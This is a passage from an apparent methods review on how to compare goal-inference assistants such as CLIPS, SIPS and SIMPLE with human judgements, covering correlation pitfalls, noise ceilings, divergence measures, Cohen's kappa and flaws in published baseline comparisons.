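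A long list of goals distorts r in a different way. If people give two goals probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, r is −1, as it should be. Adding 34 goals that people and the model both give zero probability lowers the average to 0.028 and makes the two sets of probabilities match on 34 of the 36 goals. As a result, r rises to about 0.19, although the model still ranks the two plausible goals in the opposite order from people. A model that gives those two goals 0.5 each and the other 34 zero gets 0.77, even though it doesn't predict which of the two is likelier.

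This matters for the animations, where Ying, Huang and colleagues put the probabilities of all 36 goals, for both shapes in all 100 animations, into one list of 7,200 numbers before computing r. Their model, SIMPLE, reached 0.82, while its rivals stayed below 0.6, so working out which goals to rule out was evidently not easy. Still, 0.82 does not by itself show that SIMPLE divides its probability among the plausible goals as people do. For relations, which have only three options and so little padding from implausible ones, it reached 0.78. A simple check would be to recompute r using only the goals that people or the model gave some minimum probability.

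Averaging the raters' judgements is a third reason r can mislead. If half the raters are sure the principal wants gem A and half are sure of gem B, the average is 0.5 for each. A model that gives each gem 0.5 matches the average perfectly but resembles none of the raters. An assistant using this model might also help differently, by stopping to ask or fetching a key that is passable for both gems, whereas each rater would go straight for one key.

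Ying and colleagues found such splits, for example when they asked participants whether it was ironic to write, "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." Ratings clustered towards both ends of the scale. On several such items, participants at both ends were highly confident, so they disagreed with each other rather than sharing the same doubt. The researchers compare this to the photograph of a dress that spread online because people saw it in different colours. Averaging all the viewers' answers would suggest that people are unsure of the colour, when almost everyone is certain.

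Even a correlation free of these problems doesn't show what the model is responding to. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) fitted image-recognition networks to people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures looked. Several networks predicted the ratings about equally well, but one family relied mainly on the pictures' technical quality, which tends to correlate with perceived authenticity. The networks that relied less on technical quality often used different parts of the picture from one another.

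Re Depaolini and Hasson detected the reliance on quality with *partial correlation*, which removes from a correlation whatever both sides share with some other variable z:

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a goal-inference model correlates with people's judgements at 0.80, and both correlate at 0.90 with a crude measure of how near each gem is to the principal. The partial correlation between the model and people, controlling for nearness, is (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so nearness could account for all of the agreement. This is a practical concern for goal inference because a crude rule about the latest move came close to the full model in Baker and colleagues' mazes.

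### The noise ceiling

Average judgements vary slightly from one group of people to another, so even a perfect model of human judgement would not reach r = 1. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of the highest r such a model could reach.

The calculation treats each average as a signal (what an unlimited number of raters would have averaged) plus noise. The signal is given a variance of 1, and the noise has variance v. If the raters are split at random into two halves, each half has half as many people, so its noise variance is 2v, and the two half-averages should correlate at 1/(1 + 2v). If they correlate at 0.80, v is 0.125, and two full-size panels would correlate at 1/(1 + v), or 0.89. The *Spearman–Brown correction* gets from 0.80 to 0.89 in one step. The last step is to take the square root of this corrected correlation, because a perfect model would return the signal without noise,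 so only the human averages would be noisy.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation | one half of the raters against the other | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the full average | 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) | 0.89 |
| Noise ceiling for r | √0.89 | 0.94 |

A single random split can give a correlation that is too high or too low by chance, so researchers repeat the split. Re Depaolini and Hasson, for example, made twenty random splits of 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13, and averaged the correlations before applying the other two steps.

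*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often skip the last step and treat reliability as the highest possible correlation. Reliability limits the share of variance a model can explain, which is r². In the table, the ceiling for r is 0.94, and its square is 0.89. Someone who took 0.89 as the ceiling might report that a model with r = 0.91 had passed it.

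For the animations, the split-half correlation was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations. The remaining steps give ceilings of about 0.98 and 0.99. SIMPLE's 0.82 for goals is therefore about 0.16 below what a perfect model could reach, although it is only 0.10 below the split-half correlation.

Some models are noisy too, because they draw random samples and give a different answer on each run. This lowers the ceiling to the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.89 for people and 0.90 for the model, the ceiling falls from 0.94 to 0.89. Averaging several runs of the model raises it again.

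The other complication is that people differ from one another in stable ways. Maier and colleagues worked out the effect of this for brain recordings, and the same algebra applies to ratings. People in the two camps who are sure of gem A and gem B would each give the same answer if asked again, so their ratings contain no noise in the ordinary sense. But two random halves of the raters will contain different numbers from each camp, and the formula counts the resulting mismatch as noise. If the model is meant to predict the average of these particular raters, the estimated ceiling is too low and a good model could exceed it, although the underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of raters n grows. If the model is meant to predict people in general, counting the mismatch as noise is reasonable, because who is on the panel is a matter of chance.

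A model well below the ceiling can still correlate better with the average than a typical person does. In the word study by Kolling and colleagues, two people's ratings of the same items, without context, agreed only weakly, with a reliability of 0.40 for single ratings. The average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, which puts the ceiling at 0.92. These figures imply that one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.58 with the average of eight other people's (0.40 / √(0.40 + 0.60/8)). The language models' average reached 0.73.

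A model can match the average rating better than a typical person does without being superhuman. Each person's ratings include their own quirks and mistakes, which averaging over eight people largely cancels out, and a model that predicts the average doesn't need to reproduce them. Averaging also helped the language models. Against an older set of published ratings, the four scored between 0.61 and 0.74 individually, and their average scored 0.77. Kolling and colleagues divide r by the ceiling and describe a result of 1 as human-level agreement, but a typical rater would score only about 0.63 on that scale, and the models scored 0.80.

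When researchers compare a model with individual people, they have to leave each person's own judgements out of the average they are compared with. In the word study, including someone's own rating among the eight would raise the expected correlation from about 0.58 to 0.69, even though people would agree with each other no more than before.

### Eight people and ten paths

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a small pilot study of how closely SIPS, their model of short-sighted planners, matches human goal inferences. Eight people watched an agent move along ten paths through gem mazes and judged its goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the older Boltzmann-noise method.

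The researchers designed the paths to show notable mistakes, and six of the ten were inefficient or ended in failure. On one of them, the agent takes a key, opens a door, then turns round and goes back for another key. When it turned back, people shifted from the yellow gem to the blue one. SIPS made the same shift, and its correlation with human judgements on that path was 0.99. The older method's correlation was 0.80, and it continued to rate yellow as more likely because it assumed that an agent heading for yellow could easily undo its last few steps by accident. In another example, the agent uses up its only key on the first door to the blue gem and can never reach it. SIPS inferred that the goal was blue. The older method rated red as most likely, and its estimate stayed there because no path to any goal remained that could shift it.

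A common way to put an interval around the 0.89 is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws eight people at random from the eight, allowing repeats, recomputes r, and does this thousands of times. The results show how much r might change if other people watched the same paths. They don't show how much it might change with other paths, because every sample contains the same ten. To estimate that, the researcher has to resample whole paths, because judgements at neighbouring moments of one path are alike and the probabilities of the three gems have to add up to 1.

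As a rough calculation, if each of the ten paths counts as a single independent observation, the usual 95% interval around 0.89 runs from 0.59 to 0.97, and the one around 0.51 runs from −0.18 to 0.86. If the ten paths supplied, say, 150 numbers, treating them all as independent would wrongly shrink the interval around 0.89 to between 0.85 and 0.92. The correct width is probably in between. The overlap between the two wide intervals is not a reason to dismiss the gap, because both methods were tested on the same paths. A fair test would resample the paths repeatedly and recompute the difference between the methods each time.

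Eight is also a small number of raters. In the word study, averages of eight ratings had noise ceilings between 0.85 and 0.92. If the gem judgements were that noisy, 0.89 would be about as high as any model could score, though people presumably agree more about where someone is heading than about how pleasant a word is.

The pilot is decent evidence that SIPS follows human judgement much better than the older method when agents backtrack or fail, mostly because we can see when the two methods diverge and have a good explanation for why. It isn't enough evidence to trust the scores to two decimal places, rank SIPS against a close rival, or draw conclusions about ordinary, efficient paths.

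Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used different settings for the comparison with people and the accuracy tests. They set the older method's rationality parameter to 5 for the comparison, because this brought its inferences into a range more like the human ones, and to 1 for the accuracy tests. On the paths they illustrate, SIPS had 30 samples per goal and a step that can bring back goals it has discarded. In the accuracy tests, it had ten samples per goal and no such step. The human-likeness and accuracy scores therefore describe differently tuned programs, so one can't simply treat them as measures of the same assistant.

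### Comparing distributions and errors

Distances between distributions avoid some of the problems with r. The KL divergence, taken from the human distribution to the model's, gives these results for the earlier examples:

| People | Model | r | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | −1 | 1.76 |
| 0.9, 0.1 and 34 zeros | 0.1, 0.9 and 34 zeros | 0.19 | 1.76 |

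It reflects the difference in scale in the top row, and the unused goals don't affect it. Like log loss, though, it becomes infinite if even one person picks a goal to which the model gives zero probability. That would be a problem with the animations, because Ying, Huang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. They told it to list probabilities for exactly ten goals per shape, which left the other 26 with zero.

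KL divergence also doesn't depend on how far apart two answers are. On a slider, 70 is much closer to 69 than to 5, but if each value is its own category, KL divergence treats 69 and 5 as equally different from 70. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for this by measuring the smallest average distance the responses in one set would have to move to match the other set. If half the raters answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that always answers 50 has exactly the right average but a Wasserstein distance of 50, while a model that answers 0 half the time and 100 half the time has a distance of zero. The measure requires a meaningful distance between answers, which exists for slider values and places on a map but not for gems of different colours.

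Ying and colleagues recommend both measures for comparing models with populations, using about as many samples from the model as there are people. They add that answers should be consistent across related scenes, which a histogram can't check. People who read one scene in a particular way tend to read related scenes that way too. A model that answered each question at random could reproduce the split on every question but would lack this consistency. A better model of the population would be a collection of simulated individuals, each giving consistent answers.

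A different approach looks at which problems each side gets wrong. Two systems that are both right 80% of the time will agree quite often by luck, so the raw rate of agreement is hard to interpret. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it in this way to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people. Suppose a person and an assistant each judge 100 problems, with these results:

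| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

Each is right on 80 of the 100 problems, and they are both right or both wrong on 84. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. They share 12 errors where chance would produce four, so something about those problems probably misleads both of them.

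This version of kappa records only whether each answer was right. With three gems, a person and an assistant who are both wrong may have picked different gems, which only a comparison of their answers would show. Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. If the person is right 80% of the time and the assistant 95%, they can agree on at most 85% of problems. Chance agreement is 77%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.35. An assistant that is more accurate than people must avoid some of their errors, so a low kappa is not then evidence that it reasons strangely.

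### Official answers and human answers

Many tests intended to measure human-like reasoning use no human data and instead score models against official answers supplied by the tests' makers. Ying and colleagues checked how well such answers represent people by recruiting 117 participants for nine existing benchmarks, with 30 items drawn at random from each. The topics included irony, moral judgement, social situations and what characters in stories believe. On average, the participants' judgements matched the official answer 69.7% of the time.

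| Benchmark | Options per item | Agreement with official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 2 | 82% |
| Irony identification | 2 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 3 | 45% |

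Some of the official answers look wrong. For example, the official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is unsupportive, but participants rated the remark 69 on average, on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive. A model trained to match that answer would become less human-like.

The average counts individual judgements, so it can understate how often the majority agrees with the official answer. If 70% of people agreed with that answer on every item, the majority would agree every time. Disagreement also doesn't show who is mistaken, because a participant asked what a character knows may have misread the story. People did somewhat better than guessing on social support, with 45% agreement. The researchers sorted those ratings into three categories, so by their own rule chance is 33%, not the 50% they report. The ambiguous stories, which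 are closest to inferring someone's intentions from partial evidence, had only 120 judgements for 30 items, or about four each.

The researchers draw five recommendations from this. The most basic is to use responses from many real people as the standard for human-likeness. They also recommend that test designers keep the full distribution of responses across a population instead of reducing it to a majority vote, and record how unsure each person is, which a forced choice does not record.

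The remaining two concern the problems themselves. One is that a test should start from a theory of the ability it is meant to measure. Tests of reasoning about other minds often rely on a single puzzle from developmental psychology, in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object, although one review counted 220 tasks and measures for this ability. The puzzle is also well known enough to be in language models' training data. The other is that tasks should be richer and closer to real situations, and should include ambiguous items, which designers often discard because people disagree about them. Designers still have to find out why people disagree. People may be unsure of the answer because the scene is unclear, or they may interpret a badly worded question in different ways. Only the first kind of disagreement is informative about how people infer goals.

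Ying and colleagues also suggest removing parts of the evidence and checking whether the model's judgements change in the same way as people's. For an assistant in the gem world, an experimenter could show only the principal's steps, then only the principal's words. A model that reaches human-like probabilities by a shortcut would be less likely to match the change in people's judgements each time.

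### Accuracy and correlation on the same animations

The makers of the 100 animations had assigned the shapes' goals, so they could score both human-likeness and accuracy on the same material. SIMPLE is an inverse-planning program with a physics engine. It guesses the two shapes' goals, relation and strength, simulates how they would move, and compares the simulated paths with the real ones. It then picks a stretch of the animation, favouring those with a large mismatch, and uses it to propose a better guess. After six rounds with 15 guesses in parallel, it adds up the weights of the guesses for each goal.

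Participants identified 78% of goals and 89% of relations correctly. SIMPLE had the highest accuracy of the models tested and the highest correlation with human judgements, for both goals and relations. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, a neural network trained on animations of the same kind, and a version of inverse planning that used information about which things were touching or close together but not about forces. Information about forces helps in judging whether a shape is strong enough to push an object somewhere, and therefore whether it means to. The version without it was good at recognising when two shapes were ignoring each other, but identified only 35% of the shapes' goals in those animations.

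The agreement between the two criteria is less impressive than it looks, because people were mostly right. People gave the true goal a probability of 0.78 on average, so an answer key that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a correlation of at least 0.77 with their judgements over the 36 options. The correlation would be that low only if people all agreed about every shape and were all wrong about 22% of them. If instead 22% of people picked the same wrong goal for each shape, it would be 0.96. In a separate experiment with similar animations, the most common answer was right for 97% of goals, which suggests that people's mistakes were mostly scattered. The answer key would then probably have scored higher than SIMPLE's 0.82 without modelling human judgement.

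Errors are more revealing in such a case. People and SIMPLE differed most on animations in which both shapes want the same object in different places. People identified 76% of the goals in these animations and SIMPLE identified 59%. SIMPLE's interval is wide, from 41% to 77%, because there were few such animations. When the shapes pulled against each other, SIMPLE often inferred that one was trying to hinder the other or that their goals were unrelated. The neural network tended to classify two shapes moving one object together as collaborating, and it got none of the relations right in these animations. In one scene, the green shape steals the blue object from the red shape to take it somewhere else. SIMPLE inferred the red shape's goal correctly, but for the green shape, it assigned much of the probability to the goal of keeping the object away from the red shape's destination.

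## What should an assistant's score be compared with?

On 30 gridworld problems, CLIPS gave the principal's true goal an average probability of 0.74. How good that is depends on how many goals were possible, how much the evidence revealed, and what a simpler program or a person would have scored on the same problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made most of the useful comparisons in one study. Some of these comparisons mean less, or something different, once one checks what information each system had.

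### How CLIPS interprets a request

CLIPS assumes that the principal has a plan for both themselves and the assistant. For each gem that could be the goal, it computes a *joint plan*, which covers the moves of both. Under the Boltzmann rule, moves that take less effort are more likely. CLIPS averages over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32, and considers four ways the principal might weigh their own effort against the assistant's.

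CLIPS treats the request as a summary of part of that plan. It runs the plan forward and keeps the actions worth mentioning, which are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors. It then randomly selects up to three of these to form a command, which specifies a key's colour but not which key of that colour. A language model estimates how likely someone with this command in mind would be to use the principal's exact words, but it does not infer the goal.

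Suppose the yellow gem requires one red key, while the red gem requires a red key and a blue one. Under the plan for yellow, the principal can ask only for the red key. Under the plan for red, the principal can ask for the red key, the blue key or both. If these three commands are equally likely, and the language model gives "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.03 for the red-key command and almost zero for the others, the request has a probability of 0.03 under yellow and 0.01 under red. The request is three times as likely under yellow, but the principal may still want the red gem and have mentioned only one of the two keys. If the principal's steps are six times as likely under red as under yellow, red becomes twice as likely as yellow overall, and CLIPS may fetch both keys although the principal asked for one.

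CLIPS then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost, as in the earlier example with two red keys. It doesn't update on its own actions, because its own waiting could mislead it about the principal's goal. Suppose the principal could reach the green gem alone but would need the robot to open a door to reach the blue one. Under the joint plan for green, the robot has nothing to do and stands still on 90% of its turns. Under the plan for blue, it heads for the door and stands still on only 10%. The robot is undecided, so it waits for two turns. If it counted that waiting as evidence, green would become 81 times as likely as blue, and the robot would conclude that the principal needed no help. Each further turn of waiting would make it more certain.

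The mistake is to treat the robot's waiting as evidence about the goal, when the robot waited because it didn't know the goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the model, built for an onlooker watching a human and a robot work together. That version does count the robot's moves as evidence, along with the human's, because it treats the pair as a single mind that knows the goal.

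### The problems and the results

In the gridworld problems, the principal usually takes some steps and then gives one instruction. Some instructions could refer to several keys or doors, some mention only part of what the principal needs, and some divide the work, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The 25 household problems take place in VirtualHome, a simulated home, and each has 6 to 12 possible goals. In one, the principal puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each.

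A hundred people in the United States each judged 15 of the gridworld problems, giving about 50 judgements per problem. They ticked every gem they thought likely to be the goal, then the keys or doors that the robot should deal with. Nobody judged the household problems.

The table gives the gridworld results. Precision is the share of a system's chosen keys or doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys or doors that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% more steps. The last two columns are correlations with people's average judgements.

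| System | Probability on true goal | Help: precision | Help: recall | Plan length | Match with people: goals | Match with people: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
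| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

### Chance and the best attainable score

With four gems, an assistant that ignores the evidence gives the true goal a probability of 0.25. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023, scored 0.29 with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The actions-only system scored 0.31, about 1.5 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence that it was learning anything.

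The help columns have no such reference point. Choosing a key at random has an expected precision of 0.5 if one of two keys is right, and 0.2 if one of five is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report what random help would have scored, so readers can't tell whether a precision of 0.43 is better than chance.

Ambiguity puts the best attainable score below 1, but it isn't clear how far below. If the evidence pointed to one gem in half the problems and left two equally likely in the other half, an ideal observer would average 0.75, and 0.74 would be nearly perfect. If all the problems had a clear answer, 0.74 would leave a lot of room for improvement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't calculate the ceiling, which would be hard to do because they wrote the principal's behaviour by hand instead of generating it from known rules. People's score of 0.67 can't serve as the ceiling because CLIPS exceeded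 it.

The best possible score is clearer for help, because each problem has an optimal set of keys or doors. CLIPS inferred the wrong goal on only one of the 30 problems, where the principal's steps were inefficient for their actual goal.

In the household problems, chance is between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the number of goals. CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the words-only system and 0.25 for the actions-only system. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.87, so it always brought what the principal needed but sometimes brought extra items. The words-only system had similar recall (0.96) but much lower precision (0.59). The words-only and actions-only systems both produced plans about 30% longer than those of CLIPS.

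### Removing part of the system

The words-only and actions-only systems are *ablations*, versions of CLIPS with one source of evidence removed. They share its planner, its prior and its way of choosing help, so any difference in score comes from the missing evidence. An ablation is therefore a more informative comparison than a rival program, which may differ from CLIPS in many ways.

An ablation measures what a source adds when the other is already there, which can be more than the source contributes alone. In the gridworld, words alone raise the probability on the true goal by 0.30 over chance and actions alone by 0.06, while both together raise it by 0.49, so the words add 0.43 to the actions. This can happen when the two sources rule out different goals. If the principal's walk leaves gems A and B possible, and the request leaves A and C, either source alone gives A a probability of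 0.5, and both together give it a probability of 1.

The size of the gap also depends on when the test stops. In the main results, each assistant stopped updating its posterior once the principal had spoken, because the human judges had to answer at that point. A real assistant would keep watching. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed this, the actions-only system's precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. Its plans went from 68% longer than those of CLIPS to 15% longer, compared with 26% for the words-only system, which reverses the order of the two ablations on plan length. Freezing the posterior was right for comparing the assistants' inferences with people's, but it makes an assistant that only watches look much less helpful than it would be in use.

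In the household problems, when both systems used continued updating, the actions-only system even had shorter plans on average than CLIPS, at 1.03 against 1.12. This seems to come from a single failure, in which CLIPS and the simulated principal kept adjusting to each other and got stuck.

The correlation between the actions-only system and people was only 0.15, but people had heard the request and the system hadn't. The low figure therefore mostly shows that people used the words. It doesn't show that inverse planning from actions is a poor model of people who see only actions, which could be tested only by withholding the request from people too.

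The 2023 study by Ying and colleagues did this. It used 20 animations of a human and a robot in the same kind of gridworld. Only half of the 120 participants saw the human's instruction, but all of them judged the team's goal at four or five points along each path.

| Model has the instruction | People have the instruction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.965 |
| No | No | 0.925 |
| No | Yes | 0.87 |

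The model without words closely matches people without words. The researchers chose the model's one adjustable setting, its level of randomness, from nine values to fit these same data, but the correlations stayed high across most of the range, so the choice probably didn't matter much.

Like the 2024 study, the bottom row compares an actions-only model with people who have the words, but the correlation is 0.87 rather than 0.15. Timing is probably the reason again. The 2023 judgements continue to the end of the path, where the actions-only model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.98 and everyone agreed. These easy late judgements raise the correlation. The 2024 problems stop when the principal speaks, often before the walk has revealed much about the goal.

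Another comparison keeps the evidence the same and changes what the assistant does with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a version of CLIPS with the same posterior that draws one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the plan for that goal. In the earlier puzzle with two red doors, this version 66% of the time opens the door that leads to only one of the remaining gems. Precision fell from 0.97 to 0.91 in the gridworld and from 0.87 to 0.59 in the household problems. The match with people's choices of help stayed at 0.96, so that measure alone would have given no reason to prefer either version.

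### A literal reader of instructions

An assistant that can follow instructions may not need to infer goals. The *literal listener* is a baseline that tests this. It considers every command the assistant could carry out, uses a language model to judge which one the user's words express, and follows that command. The naive version picks at random among the objects that fit the command, and the efficient version satisfies the command with the least effort.

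The efficient version of the literal listener chose the right keys or doors with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.54. The most informative comparison is with the words-only version of CLIPS, which reached 0.90 and 0.83. Neither system uses the principal's steps, so the improvement comes mostly from inferring why someone would make the request. For example, a planner can work out from the map that someone who asks for one red key needs two. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems used different language models. The researchers also made the literal listener's task easier by removing the principal's own part from joint instructions.

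Plan length exaggerates CLIPS's advantage a little more, because after the literal assistant carries out the command, the test makes it stand still while the principal finishes alone. A sensible literal assistant would presumably wait for the next request, but the principal in these problems never makes one.

The two criteria also rank the literal systems differently. The naive version was less accurate than the efficient one, but its choices correlated better with people's (0.54 against 0.47). The naive version spreads its choices over all the keys that fit, which may match a group of people who disagree with one another better than a single firm choice does.

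### People as a comparison

CLIPS outscored people on the true goal, 0.74 to 0.67, but it could give any probabilities, while people could only tick boxes. The natural way to score their answers is to divide the probability equally among the gems they ticked.

Someone who thinks three gems have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the goal would get an expected score of 0.38 by reporting those numbers. Ticking only their favourite would raise it to 0.5, and ticking all three would lower it to 0.33. A person with the same beliefs as CLIPS can therefore score above or below it, depending on how many gems they tick.

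How freely people tick depends partly on how they are paid. In the CLIPS study, a participant who ticked N gems earned 1/N of a point if the true goal was among them. This rule was meant to encourage calibrated answers, but participants would earn the most on average by ticking only the gem they thought most likely. The 2023 study instead paid by Brier score, under which the same person would have done best by ticking all three gems. Participants in both studies probably didn't work this out in detail. Still, human scores partly depend on the payment rule, so papers should report it alongside them.

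The model's lead over people also depends on the scoring rule. At the first judgement in the 2023 study, the model with instructions gave the true goal a mean probability of 0.64, and people gave it 0.51. Most of that lead disappears under the Brier score, which doesn't reward confidence the way mean probability does. The model's Brier score was 0.09 and people's was 0.10, where lower is better. The CLIPS study gives no Brier scores, so its lead of 0.07 could shrink in the same way.

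Checking whether the lead could be due to chance requires a *paired test*. CLIPS and people were scored on the same 30 problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Subtracting the scores problem by problem removes this shared difficulty. The standard errors are 0.05 for CLIPS and 0.04 for people. If the scores were uncorrelated across problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05² + 0.04²), or 0.064, and a gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. If they correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.03, and the gap is more than twice that. The published averages are not enough to calculate the actual correlation.

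The program's lead over people on help, 0.97 to 0.83 in precision, is large enough to be convincing without a paired comparison. Part of the lead probably comes from route planning. A program that searches thousands of routes can easily work out which of two keys saves a couple of steps, while a person would find this tedious, even if both understand the principal equally well.

An assistant's human-likeness score can be compared with how well individual people match the group average. The median participant's answers correlated with the average at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help, and the top quarter of participants had correlations of at least 0.94 and 0.95. CLIPS, at 0.93 and 0.96, matched the average about as well as a participant at the cutoff for the top quarter. As the section on similarity explained, predicting an average is easier for a model that doesn't share any one person's quirks.

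### Problems that suit the assistant

CLIPS's developers wrote the problems used in all of these comparisons, basing them on communication they had observed in exploratory studies. But the problems vary in the ways that CLIPS is built to handle, such as vague references, partial requests and shared work, and every instruction is sincere and possible to carry out. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (2025) places a language-model assistant in the same gridworld and adds irrelevant and invalid instructions. A model that treats every request as a summary of a good plan might handle these badly.

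The principal in the tests of help is a program that follows a scripted route where it can and otherwise an approximately optimal joint plan. If the assistant's behaviour becomes ten times more likely under random movement than under helpful movement, the principal stops cooperating and finishes alone. This is close to the partner model that CLIPS uses. A person who dawdled or changed their mind would be a harder test, and the 2023 model was already sensitive to a principal standing idle for a few extra turns.

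CLIPS also starts with every goal equally likely. That is reasonable for coloured gems, but in a real kitchen some meals are much more common than others. A test with realistic frequencies would need another baseline, such as always predicting what the person usually does, which is the habit rule in Doering and colleagues' simulated walks.

None of this undermines the ablations, since the reduced systems faced the same problems and principal. But it does limit what we can conclude from the absolute scores. A precision of 0.97 on these 30 problems is weak evidence of how often CLIPS would fetch the right thing for a stranger.

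### General-purpose models

A comparison with a general-purpose model is meant to show whether a specialised program is worth building. The GPT-4V result can't show this, because its score reflects errors in reading the image at least as much as errors in inferring goals. People watched an animation of the principal's movements and CLIPS received an exact description of every wall, key and door, while GPT-4V received only the animation's last frame. It often misread the picture, and sometimes referred to labelled objects that weren't there. Its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise fairly coherent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it might have done much better with a symbolic description.

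Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original 30 problems with a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest test is in *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), which adapts 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 text scenarios. It tests a language-model assistant, Tomcat, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B. The comparison group is 52 science and engineering students, who did ten scenarios each.

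Tomcat had two variants. One received nearly the same material as the students, including two worked scenarios, although the students saw animations and the model received grids of text. The other received seven solved examples with step-by-step reasoning, plus extra rules, such as a reminder to infer the desired gem from the principal's movement and words. The table shows how often each identified the principal's goal.

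| | Same material as students | Seven examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

The claim that Tomcat performs about as well as people rests on its 85% score, but it compares a model that was given seven examples with students who were given none. When GPT-4o had the same information as the students, it scored 30 points lower than they did. Which comparison is fair depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an assistant to deploy can give it as many examples as they like, so they can use the second column. Testing whether the model understands principals as readily as people do would need the first column, or a new comparison in which the students also see the seven examples. Saad and colleagues also settled on seven examples by trial, and if they did so on the same 20 scenarios, the 85% is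 somewhat too high.

The difference between the model's 85% and the students' 80% is not statistically significant (p = 0.82). This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because the model was tested on only 20 scenarios and got 17 right. A 95% interval for its accuracy on similar scenarios runs from about 64% to 95%, so it could be much worse or much better than the students. The test also treated the students' 520 answers as independent, although each student gave ten of them and some scenarios were much harder than others, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 93%.

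Saad and colleagues compared the two variants of Tomcat using *McNemar's test*, a paired test that uses only the scenarios where one variant was right and the other wrong. For GPT-4o, the published figures imply that there were nine such scenarios, and the coached variant was right in eight. If the variants were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the coached variant was right in all four such scenarios, and a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

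Effect sizes are meant to show how large a difference is, whatever the sample size, but the ones in this study are easy to misread. For the paired tests, the measure is the difference in wins divided by the number of scenarios on which the variants disagreed. GPT-4o's improvement of 35 points scores (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78, while DeepSeek-R1's improvement of 20 points scores the maximum of 1.00 because it never lost a scenario. For comparisons with the students, the measure is Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's 30-point shortfall has a V of only 0.13, which counts as small. But with 520 human answers and 20 from the model, V could barely exceed 0.35 even if the model got everything wrong. A plain difference in percentage points, with an interval around it, would be more informative.

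One result in the study shows why trivial baselines matter. Tomcat also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear, and 12 of the 20 were unclear. GPT-4o with the students' material got 60% right and identified every unclear instruction. A program that always answered "unclear" would have had the same results.

Even if an assistant outscores another in a fair comparison on one set of puzzles, it may not do so on others. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that the model can agree closely with people on a single task while its judgements remain brittle across similar ones. One test checked whether the model's inferences were consistent with its own predictions. The researchers took GPT-4o's predictions of what someone with given beliefs and desires would do, and worked out from them what it should infer from the person's behaviour. Its actual inferences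 often didn't match. CLIPS can't fail this test, because it derives its inferences from its predictions by Bayes' rule.

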